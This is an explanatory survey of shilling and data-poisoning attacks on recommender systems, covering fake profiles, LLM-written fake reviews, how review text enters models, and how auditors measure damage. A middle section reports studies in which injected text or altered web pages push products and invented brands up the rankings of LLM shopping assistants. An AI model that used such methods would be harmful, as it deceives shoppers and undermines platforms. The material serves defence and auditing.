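# Fake reviews written by language models as poison for recommender systems, and how well they can be detected

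## How fake reviews can poison a recommender

A recommender system is software that picks which products, films, restaurants or videos a user sees first. Online shops such as Amazon and review sites such as Yelp use them. Most learn from earlier customers' star ratings, purchases, clicks and, in some systems, the text of reviews. Nearly anyone can open an account and add to this data, so a seller can create fake customers who praise a product, in the hope that the recommender will show it to more real people. Computer scientists have studied this kind of manipulation since the early 2000s, but for most of that time they looked only at star ratings. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made it cheap to write a review for every fake customer.

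### Learning from a table of ratings

The simplest recommenders start from a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and whatever ratings users have given. Most cells are empty, so the recommender estimates the missing ratings and shows each user the items with the highest estimates. Researchers call this collaborative filtering because it uses other people's ratings to estimate each user's missing ones.

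In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) give an example of an imaginary book recommender. Ratings run from 0 (strong dislike) to 1. Alice has rated four books, and the system must predict her rating of Item 6, a book by an author named Eve. The table shows Alice, the three genuine users with the most similar taste, and two of the five fake profiles Eve added.

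| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

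The last column is a correlation over the books that both people rated. It is 1 when their ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Before Eve adds her rows, User 3 is Alice's nearest match. User 3 gave Item 6 a 0.0, so the system predicts 0.0 for Alice and doesn't recommend the book to her. If Eve adds only the row Fake A, which copies Alice's ratings exactly, it becomes Alice's nearest match and the prediction rises to 1.0. The system then recommends Item 6 to Alice, although no genuine user has changed a rating.

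Averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect but does not remove it. The plain average of the three nearest genuine users is 0.13. One fake row displaces User 2 and raises the average to 0.40, and a second displaces User 4 and raises it to 0.67. The example assumes that Eve knows the ratings she is copying, and Burke and colleagues concede that a real attacker could hardly match them so precisely.

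Working systems of this type use a slightly more careful formula. The predicted rating of user *u* for item *i* is

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

where the sum runs over the most similar users *v* who have rated the item (often twenty of them), *w* is the similarity, and each barred *r* is a user's own average rating. The system starts from Alice's average and then adds the amount by which her neighbours liked the item more or less than they usually like things, with closer neighbours counting for more. A fake row does its damage by having a high *w* and a rating for the item far above its own average.

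Some recommenders compare columns instead of rows, looking for items with a similar pattern of ratings to the ones Alice already likes. These are harder to manipulate. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) point out in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that an attacker who adds whole rows can still alter only part of any column, because genuine users filled in the rest. Newer systems, including those that use neural networks, represent each user and each item as a list of numbers and adjust the numbers until they reproduce the known ratings. Those ratings include the false rows, which can therefore influence the result.

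### Data poisoning and the shilling attack

Data poisoning means adding false records to the data a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, define the attack as a before-and-after difference. Let *D* be the genuine records, *D*ₐ the false ones, and Φ the recommender's output for the item in question, such as its predicted rating or its place in a list. The attacker wants the *D*ₐ that makes

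$$\Phi(D \cup D_a) - \Phi(D)$$

as large as possible. An outsider can rarely compute this, because platforms keep their models and much of their data private. Attackers in the published experiments therefore follow a fixed recipe or practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in recommender that they train themselves.

Researchers who study recommenders usually call this a shilling attack. A shill poses as an ordinary customer to praise a product, and *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) applied the word to invented users who vouch for an item. Shilling requires only an account and a rating form, which any customer has. Data poisoning is a broader term that covers any model that learns from data, but many researchers treat the two as synonyms when discussing recommenders. Model poisoning is different from both. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*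 (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as interference with the training computation itself, for instance through corrupted updates from users' devices.

An attacker may want to promote an item ("push" in the literature) or demote one ("nuke"). Most current studies test only promotion. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the usual justification that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it. That is true of a ranked list, but a restaurant owner with a grudge against one rival would more likely attack that rival directly, and there is less recent evidence about such attacks.

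### Inside a fake profile

A fake profile is all the ratings and reviews from one invented account. The target item is the product or place the attacker wants to promote or demote. The attacker gives it the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. The attacker also rates some filler items and leaves the rest of the catalogue unrated. The filler ratings make the account look like an ordinary customer's and allow the recommender to match it with real users.

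Many profiles also contain selected items, which the attacker chooses for more than camouflage, usually to reach a particular audience. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of an author of children's fantasy who would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. Her fake accounts would give top marks to both her own book and the books those fans love. These matching ratings make her book look similar to the others in a column-comparing recommender, so the attack works even there. The simplest attacks don't use selected items.

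### The early attacks, and how they gave themselves away

Later work builds on an experiment by Lam and Riedl. They took about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users from MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, and chose 22 target films that had between zero and more than 2,600 ratings each. Then they added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. In the random attack, each fake user rated every non-target film with a number drawn from a bell curve around the overall average of 3.6 stars. In the average attack, the curve was centred on each film's own average, which many sites display.

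Adding 100 fake users of the average type to the recommender that compares users raised the target films' predicted ratings by 1.3 stars on a five-star scale. A user's top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11.5 afterwards. Obscure films rose most, which is a problem for any shop because new products start with few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. The recommender that compares items was much more resistant, and even the strongest promotion attack left fewer than one target film in the average top 40. Demotion attacks worked against both recommenders when the fake users imitated film averages. When the fake users gave random ratings, the attack had the opposite effect on the item-comparing recommender, which recommended the target films more than three times as often as before.

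The attack used a hundred accounts among 7,463, about 1.3 per cent, but each rated the entire catalogue. Together they entered some 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the genuine users combined, who had rated about 134 films each on average. Lam and Riedl had made no effort to hide the attack, and they noted that an operator could catch it simply by looking for accounts with unreasonably many ratings. It would have been harder to detect from the system's overall accuracy, because the average prediction error grew by at most 0.023 stars.

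Later laboratory attacks no longer rated every item. Mobasher and colleagues report that the average attack can work just as well against user-comparing systems when each fake account rates only a small subset of the items. They also describe the bandwagon attack, which uses best-sellers as selected items. Because so many genuine users have rated best-sellers, a fake profile full of them will overlap with almost anyone's, and the attacker needs no data from the site to know which products are popular.

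All three recipes still produce accounts that resemble each other, because the accounts draw their ratings by the same rule and give the same extreme rating to the same target. Real customers disagree with each other and have odd gaps and favourites, so the fake accounts stand out as a group once a defender knows the rule. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, used this similarity to detect fake accounts with two statistical methods that needed no labelled examples of fraud, and reported high accuracy.

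Defenders had not solved the rating-only problem. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) tested three detectors. One found none of the fake users in data from Douban, a Chinese review site, when the attack was very small (an injection ratio of 0.01). A uniform pattern reveals an attack only if enough fake users share it. Another detector caught hardly any fake users in data from the product-review site Ciao, whatever the type or size of attack.

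### What language models changed

A profile with ratings but no text stands out on any site where customers normally write reviews. Attackers could write the text by hand, which is slow, or reuse the same few sentences, which is as easy to spot as the random attack. Early text generators helped only a little. Yang and colleagues, who had built an attack around GPT-2, a language model from 2019, found that its reviews contained wrong facts, repeated phrases, and claims that did not follow from each other.

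Current models write fluent text that fits the item. An invented customer can give one hotel three stars because the room was quiet but breakfast ran out by nine, and give the target five stars for reasons that suit its actual features. Yang and colleagues describe such reviews as plausible justifications for the ratings, which make the customer's profile look more natural and may also persuade readers. Gu and colleagues go further and have the model play a customer with an invented age, occupation and tastes, rating and reviewing items in character. The attacker designs this customer starting from basic facts about the target, such as its title and category, and needs none of the platform's rating data.

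Language models have removed almost all the work of writing fake reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders' (2025)* describes them as an instantaneous and multilingual means of producing fake product reviews. Mobasher and colleagues divide the effort of an attack into knowledge, meaning what the attacker must find out about the system, and execution, meaning the work of entering profiles. A language model reduces the knowledge effort and the writing part of execution. It does not supply accounts, and a site can still limit how fast a new account builds up a profile. Good prose also doesn't hide the fact that a batch of accounts all gave five stars to one product. Defenders can use language models too. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite LoRec, a system that uses a language model to estimate how fraudulent each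 user looks and gives suspicious users less weight in training.

### Fake reviews and machine-written reviews

A fake review does not report a real experience of the product or place, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A machine-written review is one whose text a language model produced. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a good deal when judging detectors. In 2001, Sony Pictures admitted to promoting films with quotes from critics who did not exist. Those reviews were fake, but no language model was involved. If a diner dictates complaints about a real meal to a chatbot and posts the paragraph it produces, the review is machine-written but honest.

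US law also judges a review by whether the reviewer had real experience, not by whether a language model wrote it. The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, bans, among other things, buying and selling fake reviews. The FTC's announcement describes fake reviews as those that misrepresent themselves as the work of someone who does not exist, "such as AI-generated fake reviews", or of someone who had no actual experience with the business or its products. Software that recognised machine-written text perfectly would therefore still flag a diner who used a language model to review a real meal, and miss a person hired to write fake reviews without one.

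### What an assessment has to find out

The first question about a particular recommender is whether review text affects its rankings. Many recommenders learn only from who rated, bought or clicked what. In those systems, the wording of a fake review can make its rating look genuine and sway human readers, but it cannot by itself change the item's ranking. If the text does affect rankings, the next question is how many more real users would see the target item after an attack of a size that someone could plausibly carry out. The last question is who would notice the attack, which could be software that examines the text, customers who read it, or platform staff who can also see which accounts posted, when, and what else they reviewed.

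## Checking whether review text can reach the ranking

The wording of a fake review cannot directly affect a recommender that learns only from ratings, purchases and clicks. It can still affect the recommender indirectly if shoppers read the review and then click or buy.

A review-based recommender also turns review text into features of users and items. The words of a fake review can change such a model during training, and they can change its predictions later, because many trained models take an item's reviews as input each time they estimate a rating. Shopping assistants built on language models can also be exposed to fake reviews. They fetch product pages or other web pages when a customer asks a question, and any reviews on those pages become part of the model's input.

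### Training versus prediction

The difference between training and prediction determines how fast an attack works and how an operator can undo it. Suppose a trained recommender *f* has internal settings θ and predicts user *u*'s rating of item *i* from the user's past reviews *S*ᵤ and the item's past reviews *S*ᵢ. Prediction-time insertion adds a fake review *s* to the item's reviews and leaves θ alone:

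$$\hat r_{u,i} = f_{\theta}(u, i, S_u, S_i \cup \{s\})$$

With data poisoning, the next round of training produces different settings, θ′. Every later prediction uses θ′, including predictions about items the attacker never reviewed.

*Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that most review-based recommenders use reviews at prediction time to capture the latest information. Its attack, ARG, adds one generated review at that stage, whereas RAGAN, by Yang and colleagues, adds complete fake profiles to the training data. Deleting an inserted review ends its effect at the next prediction, but after data poisoning the operator has to delete the false records and retrain the model.

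### How DeepCoNN turns reviews into a rating

Zheng and colleagues introduced DeepCoNN in 2017. It was one of the first neural networks to predict ratings from reviews, and researchers still use it as a comparison. For example, it might have to predict how Alice would rate Eve's book.

The system joins all the reviews Alice has written into one long user document, and all the reviews of Eve's book into an item document. It replaces each word with a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Each document then goes through its own text network, which contains many small filters. A filter slides along the document a few words at a time and produces a high value where it finds the kind of phrase it has learned to respond to, such as a complaint about a dull ending. The network keeps only the filter's highest value. With a three-word window, feature *j* of a document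 is

$$z_j = \max_t \; \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_j \cdot [x_t, x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}] + b_j\right)$$

where the *x* are the word lists, *w* and *b* are the filter's learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The final layers combine the features of the two documents into a predicted rating. During training, the system compares its predictions with real ratings and adjusts the filters and final layers to reduce the error.

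In this design, all users' predictions for Eve's book rely on the same item document, so adding one fake review changes the input to every prediction. Because the network keeps only the highest value of each filter, one strongly worded phrase can set a feature for the whole book, however many milder reviews the document contains.

However, the fake review must first get into the document. In *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, Sachdeva and McAuley (2020) limited DeepCoNN's documents to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other systems use a random sample of reviews or only the most recent ones. Favouring recent reviews helps an attacker, who can keep posting new ones.

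### Other designs, and how they dilute the text

Other systems use text in different ways, and some use it only during training. The table gives the main families.

| Family | Example | Use of the text | Can a new review act without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | HFT | Shapes each item's numbers during training | No |
| Text network | DeepCoNN | Becomes features of the user and item | Yes, if the operator updates the item document |
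| Attention network | NARRE, MPCN | As above, but some reviews count more than others | Yes, if the network gives the review weight |
| Graph network | RGCL | Adds information to the links between users and items | Yes, if the operator adds the review to the graph |
| Language model | Llama or Qwen, given a prompt | Sits in the prompt, in full or as a summary | Yes, if it enters the prompt or summary |

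Many of these models also know which user and which item they are dealing with. The simplest way to use that knowledge ignores text altogether:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i$$

Here α is the general level of all ratings, and the two β terms, called biases, are how generous the user tends to be (β_u) and how well people rate the item (β_i). Matrix factorization adds a term for how well the user's tastes match the item, also learned from ratings alone. Sachdeva and McAuley built DeepCoNN++, a version of DeepCoNN that adds α and the two biases to the text network's output. The text network then only has to predict what those three terms leave unexplained, which is often little. NARRE includes the same three terms by default.

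Dilution protects a recommender against the text of a fake review but not against its star rating. A batch of five-star ratings raises β_i the next time the recommender is trained, regardless of the text.

### How much reviews add to accuracy

Sachdeva and McAuley argued that the field had overstated the benefit of reviews. They compared ten methods on reviews from six Amazon product categories and from BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site. They ran the methods on each full dataset and on a denser subset in which every user and item had at least five reviews. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted ratings for four of the fourteen tests, where lower is better.

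| Data | Biases only | HFT | DeepCoNN | DeepCoNN++ | NARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, full | 1.436 | 1.370 | 1.412 | 1.403 | 1.413 |
| Toys and games, full | 1.376 | 1.320 | 1.382 | 1.322 | 1.333 |
| Video games, full | 1.543 | 1.531 | 1.583 | 1.532 | 1.539 |
| Toys and games, dense | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.830 | 0.786 | 0.791 |

DeepCoNN did worse than the biases alone in thirteen of the fourteen tests. HFT, the oldest of the text-based methods, was the best of all ten methods on six of the seven full data sets. But its advantage over the biases ranged from about 5 per cent on clothing to under 1 per cent on video games. Text made the most difference for items with few reviews.

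Sachdeva and McAuley then replaced a growing share of the reviews with empty text and retrained the models. DeepCoNN and MPCN, which rely on text alone, became much less accurate. The accuracy of DeepCoNN++ and NARRE hardly changed, and Sachdeva and McAuley suspected the bias terms were the reason.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) revisited the question in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*. They used eight Amazon categories and added language models to the comparison. In one experiment they removed some or all of the reviews. In another they shuffled the review texts among users and items but left the ratings in place. The error barely changed in either experiment, both for RGCL and for a language model fine-tuned on past ratings and one-sentence summaries of reviews.

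A language model with no training for the task, by contrast, generally predicted ratings better with no reviews at all. But its predictions got worse when it received the wrong reviews, and on video games its average error rose from 0.84 to 1.02 stars. This shows that the text was affecting its output. An attacker needs only that influence, so a study that finds reviews add nothing to accuracy does not show that a recommender is safe from fake ones.

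The two studies disagree about DeepCoNN, which became more accurate without reviews in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Its average error on musical instruments fell by 0.51 stars. Tan and colleagues gave the model at most ten reviews per user or item and cut each to 40 tokens, and they suggest this shortening as a possible cause. The result probably reflects that set-up more than DeepCoNN in general.

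### Recommenders trained on machine-written reviews

Text made a larger difference in Ziv, Unger and Geva's *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026), which used 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews written between 2002 and 2012, before ChatGPT. Their recommender combined the identities of the user and hotel with the most recent reviews by that user and of that hotel. They trained one version without text, one with the original reviews, and one with reviews that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to read better and match the customer's ratings.

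For the ranking test, they hid a hotel the user had given five stars and mixed it with 99 hotels the user had not reviewed. NDCG@10 is higher when the hidden hotel ranks closer to the top of the first ten.

| Text used | Typical rating error (RMSE) | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.154 | 0.094 |
| Original reviews | 1.014 | 0.114 |
| Rewritten reviews | 1.029 | 0.102 |

The original reviews improved both measures. The rewritten ones reduced the rating error nearly as much, but their effect on the ranking was too small to be statistically significant. Rewriting made the reviews more alike and cut the collection's vocabulary from about 193,000 different words to 103,000, which gives a recommender less information for distinguishing customers' tastes. Ziv and colleagues did not test the biases-only model that did so well in Sachdeva and McAuley's study, so the benefit of text may look larger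 than it would against a stronger baseline.

Ziv and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write reviews using only the ratings and facts about the hotel and the stay. A recommender trained on human reviews still worked well when given these reviews at prediction time. A recommender trained on the machine-written reviews did worse with both human and machine-written text. This was not an attack, since every review kept a real customer's rating and the reviews didn't target any hotel. But the results suggest that a recommender trained on human reviews will not ignore a fake review just because a language model wrote it.

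### A test an auditor can run

Small differences in a recommender's design can change whether review text affects the ranking, so none of these experiments can answer the question for a particular platform. An auditor with access to an offline copy of the platform's recommender can test it directly. The auditor records the top ten recommendations for a fixed group of genuine users, changes the review text but keeps every rating, date and account the same, and computes the lists again.

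The quickest check is to blank all the reviews, but this can mislead because a model that wasn't trained on empty reviews may rank items differently just because the input is unfamiliar. Shuffling the texts at random keeps the wording normal but breaks the link between each text and its item. Swapping is the most similar to an attack. The auditor exchanges the texts of a well-liked item and a disliked one of the same kind, then checks whether the disliked item rises in the ranking.

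The auditor should run each version twice, first on the existing trained model and then after retraining on the altered text. The first run tests whether text inserted at prediction time can affect the ranking, and the second tests whether text in the training data can. Retraining usually changes some recommendations even when the data stay the same, because training starts from random numbers. A few retrainings on the original data show how much change to expect by chance.

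The comparison has to use rankings as well as rating errors. Suppose the biases give Eve's book 4.10 stars for Alice and the review text adds 0.05. This barely changes accuracy, but if the tenth book on Alice's list has 4.12, the text moves Eve's book into the top ten. Tan and colleagues measured only rating errors. Sachdeva and McAuley also ran a small ranking check, in which each model had to pick a user's top-rated item from six, and reported that the results mostly agreed with the rating errors. In one case, however, DeepCoNN++ picked correctly 50 per cent of the time and NARRE 25 per cent, although NARRE had the slightly lower error. Such round figures may come from very few test cases.

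A negative result is more trustworthy if items with few reviews are checked separately, since an average over the whole catalogue can hide a large effect on new products. The test should also cover the whole system, not only the model that predicts ratings, because review text may enter elsewhere, for instance through the search index or a program that scores how positive the reviews are. If the lists stay the same under every version, the wording of a fake review has no direct effect on the ranking, and the assessment can concentrate on ratings and accounts.

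### Assistants that read text when they answer

Text more clearly matters for language-model assistants, because it is most of what they receive. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how far added text could move a product up an assistant's list in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected Amazon search results for 200 products in each of 15 categories and gave each list of ten to one of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The product they tried to promote was always the last on the list. Without added text, it never reached the assistant's top five, because the models largely kept the order in which they received the products.

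The CORE method appends text to the target product's description. One variant adds a string of characters found by mathematical optimisation. In the other two, a language model drafts a passage and revises it until the assistant's ranking comes close to the desired one. In one of these, the passage is an argument for choosing the product, and in the other it is a customer's account of buying it and comparing it with the alternatives. The promotion figures below are ranges across the four models for home and kitchen products.

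| Added text | Target ranked first | Perplexity | Fluency (1–5) | Judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30–31 | 4.7 | 12.0% |
| Character string | 30.5–34.0% | 1,488–1,572 | 1.2 | 98.5% |
| Argument | 77.0–83.5% | 68–75 | 3.7 | 62.1% |
| Review style | 78.5–83.5% | 31–33 | 4.6 | 18.4% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would easily catch the character strings, but the review-style passages scored almost the same as untouched descriptions. The last two columns come from 20 people who rated samples for fluency and judged whether someone had manipulated them. They suspected 18.4 per cent of the review-style samples and 12 per cent of the untouched ones. With so few judges, the gap is too small to show that readers can tell the two apart.

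Over all 15 categories, Jin and colleagues report averages of 80.3 per cent for first place and 91.4 per cent for the top five, but those figures take the best-performing kind of text in each case. Conditions also favoured the attacker in all the results, because the experimenters put the text directly into the material the assistant received and tuned it through repeated queries. Someone who posts a review on a real shopping site cannot choose which reviews an assistant fetches or which rival products appear beside the one reviewed.

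The effect is also weaker when competing products carry their own added text. When each of the top three products had a different kind of added text, the one with the review-style passage came first in more than 70 per cent of trials if it was listed first in the assistant's input. If it was listed last, after the product with the argument and then the one with the character string, it came first in only 26.5 to 30 per cent.

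Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, studied assistants that search the web, in response to a Chinese television investigation of March 2026 that exposed businesses posting fake reviews online to get invented brands into chatbots' recommendations. They ran real searches for 225 products, saved copies of ten result pages for each, and replaced the main real brand in the top three copies with an invented one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then recommended products from the altered pages.

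The invented brand appeared in 42.7 per cent of the answers. The rate ranged from 13.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8 per cent for the most susceptible model. When the brand appeared, it ranked first 57 per cent of the time and in the top three 84 per cent of the time. It never appeared in 275 answers based on unaltered pages. The models recommended the invented brand in 81.7 per cent of answers about dining but only 22.8 per cent of those about phones and computers, where they already agreed on which real brands to recommend.

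When a single altered page was the top search result, it got the invented brand into 27 per cent of the answers from the two most susceptible models. When the page ranked second to tenth, it succeeded 1 to 4 per cent of the time. Luo and Chen ran this part of the study on six models with downloadable weights and only for digital products, which were among the harder targets. They did not test whether an attacker could get a page to the top, but in 52.4 per cent of searches the first result was a forum, blog or similar page open to any account holder.

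A real page with only a brand name changed keeps the detail and credibility of the original, so this attack differs from posting a fake review. Luo and Chen also tried replacing the page's whole text with an invented review, which worked better than the name change on eleven of the twelve models. Inserting one promotional paragraph into a real page was the weakest method on average, apparently because the page still mentioned the real brands, which competed with the promoted one.

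Simple defences did little good. An instruction to distrust unfamiliar brands increased the share of answers containing the fake by 10.5 percentage points on average. Accepting only brands mentioned on at least four of the ten pages removed the fake in 90 per cent of cases, but also removed 63 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Moving professionally edited pages ahead of user-written ones removed no legitimate recommendations and lowered the rate from 50.4 to 42.1 per cent on the six models that Luo and Chen tested.

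Both studies leave the training data and the models' settings unchanged, so the added text influences only answers for which the assistant receives it. An auditor can therefore test an assistant without retraining anything, by saving the pages it fetched for a set of typical questions and asking again with the review text removed or swapped. Because both studies found that position had a strong effect, the auditor should keep the pages in the same order, then repeat the test with the target product in several positions.

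## Setting up the test and measuring the damage

Swapping review texts can only show whether wording affects a ranking. To measure how far an attacker could move a particular item, a tester adds fake profiles to an offline copy of the platform's data, retrains the recommender, and counts how many more genuine users would see the item. The result depends heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know and how many accounts they control, so the tester has to settle those assumptions first.

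### Fixing the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

Security researchers call this set of assumptions a threat model. The usual goal is to promote one item to all genuine users who have not yet rated it, but some attackers want to reach a narrower audience. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) includes attacks on a single group of users, and measures them by the promoted item's hit ratio inside the group minus its hit ratio outside. An average over all users would understate these attacks' success.

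Published tests differ most in what the attacker knows. In the main experiment of *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker knows the recommender's design, settings and all its training data. R-Trojan, an attack from *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), needs all the training data but not the design. Its successor, RAGAN, also works when the attacker has only half the data. In the test by Chiang and colleagues, the attacker sees only the recommender's predicted ratings but can check them without limit, which few platforms would allow.

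A tester who uses a surrogate model to build the attack should measure the damage on a different model. Yang and colleagues tested RAGAN on DeepCoNN and DeepCoNN++, but DeepCoNN++ was also their surrogate. The DeepCoNN++ results therefore describe an attacker who knows the recommender's design exactly.

The budget has two parts, the attack size and the number of ratings in each fake profile. Yang and colleagues give each profile as many ratings as the average genuine user and set the attack size to 3 per cent, because differences between attacks are easy to see at that level. This is a good reason when comparing attacks, but it doesn't show how many accounts a real seller could run.

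### Training with and without the fake profiles

The test then has five steps.

1. Filter the genuine data and split it into training and test parts. Add fake records only to the training part.
2. Draw target items separately from popular and unpopular items.
3. Train the recommender on the clean data several times, each time from a different random starting point (a seed), and record each target's rank and predicted rating for every genuine user.
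4. For each target, add the fake profiles, retrain with the same seeds, and record the same figures.
5. Average over the seeds, then report the spread across targets as well as the mean.

The test needs a separate step for popularity because obscure items are easier to move, as Lam and Riedl found with films. Huang and colleagues used ten random targets and ten unpopular ones. In their smaller film data set, "unpopular" meant fewer than six ratings.

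Huang and colleagues trained each model 30 times because the recommendations changed from one run to the next. On the same film data, an attack size of 0.5 per cent raised the average hit ratio of random targets from 0.0025 to 0.0034. Among 943 genuine users, that is less than one extra person per target, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown no change or a fall.

Repeating the test takes a lot of computation, however. Twenty targets and 30 seeds require training 600 poisoned models, plus 30 clean ones that all the targets can share. If the recommender is slow to train, the tester will have to use fewer seeds and accept a less precise answer. Testing prediction-time insertion takes much less computation because it needs no retraining.

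Before starting, the tester should check whether the recommender uses the number of stars. Huang and colleagues convert every rating to a 1, which records only that the user rated the item. A one-star review then has the same effect as a five-star review, so the experiment cannot test whether bad ratings demote an item.

### Hit ratio and NDCG

Let *U*ₜ be the genuine users who have not rated target item *t*, and let rankᵤ(*t*) be the target's position in user *u*'s recommendations. The hit ratio is the share of these users whose top ten includes the target:

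$$\mathrm{HR@10} = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u \in U_t} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}_u(t) \le 10]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. NDCG@10 gives more credit for a higher place:

$$\mathrm{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u \in U_t} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}_u(t) \le 10]}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}_u(t))}$$

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how high the attacker's item ranks in the recommendations. First place earns 1, third place 0.5, tenth place 0.289, and anything lower 0. The general formula divides by the best possible score, but with a single target that score is 1, so the division has no effect. Recommender researchers normally use NDCG to measure how well a system ranks items the user likes, so a high value is good. In an attack test, only the attacker's item counts as "relevant", so a high value means more damage.

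Suppose the attacker promotes Eve's book and five genuine users have not rated it. The table shows the book's predicted rating and rank for each user, before and after the attack.

| User | Stars before | Stars after | Rank before | Rank after | NDCG credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4.3 | 4.8 | 14 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Ben | 4.1 | 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 0.500 |
| Carla | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12 | 10 | 0.289 |
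| Dan | 2.9 | 4.1 | 310 | 95 | 0 |
| Fay | 3.0 | 4.3 | 280 | 60 | 0 |

Three of the five users now have the book in their top ten, so HR@10 rises from 0 to 0.6. NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.5 + 0.289) / 5, or about 0.36.

Dividing NDCG@10 by HR@10 gives the average credit per hit, which is about 0.60 here. With a single target, this average cannot fall below 0.289, the credit for tenth place. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on DeepCoNN, HR@10 was 0.332 and NDCG@10 was 0.097, a ratio of about 0.29, so nearly all the hits must have been at the very bottom of the list.

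The book's rise from 310th to 95th place for Dan changes neither measure. *IndirectAD* (2025) therefore also reports the target's average rank among all items, which in this example improves from about 128 to 34. It counts hits in the top 20 instead of the top ten. A longer list can only raise the hit ratio, so ratios for different list lengths are not comparable. The ratio also depends on the size of the catalogue. An item placed at random among 900 would reach the top ten for about 1.1 per cent of users, but among 90,000 for only about 0.01 per cent.

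### Prediction shift and overall accuracy

Prediction shift is the average change in the target's predicted rating:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{u \in U_t} \left(\hat r^{\,\text{after}}_{u,t} - \hat r^{\,\text{before}}_{u,t}\right)$$

In the example, the five changes are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 1.2 and 1.3 stars, and the average is 0.7. A change matters only if it moves the book above other items in a user's ranking. Dan and Fay have the two largest changes but still don't see the book, while Carla's prediction rises by only 0.1 stars, enough to bring it into her top ten.

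A large shift in predicted ratings can leave every ranking unchanged. If the fake profiles are full of high ratings, the retrained recommender may raise its predictions for all items by about the same amount. The tester can correct for this by computing the average shift for a sample of untargeted items and subtracting it from the shift for the targeted items.

The two measures can also rank attacks differently. *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu et al., 2026) compared several older attacks on a matrix-factorization recommender for pet supplies. The random attack produced a shift of 0.99 stars and an HR@10 of 0.070. An attack that used selected items produced a smaller shift of 0.87 stars but a higher HR@10 of 0.116.

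Prediction shift also has a ceiling, since an item already predicted at 4.8 stars can gain only 0.2. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) corrects for this by dividing the change by the distance to five stars. Alice's increase from 4.3 to 4.8 is 71 per cent of the maximum. The correction makes it easier to compare items with different starting points, but it still does not measure how many people see them.

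Overall accuracy is an even worse measure of promotion. The Amazon Musical Instruments data, which many of these studies use, contains 10,261 reviews of 900 items. Holding back a tenth of the reviews for testing gives about 1,026 ratings, or just over one per item. If an attack makes every prediction for the target item wrong by one more star, the average error over the test set grows by about 0.001 stars, which an operator who monitors only that average will not notice.

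Fake ratings can also worsen predictions for other items, but Gu and colleagues found that most attacks on rating-only recommenders had little effect on the average error. They treat a small change as a sign of stealth. Wang and colleagues use overall performance only to judge untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the whole recommender worse.

### Perplexity

Perplexity describes the text of a fake review and not the damage it does. A language model reads the review word by word (strictly, token by token) and assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. For a review *s* of ℓ words,

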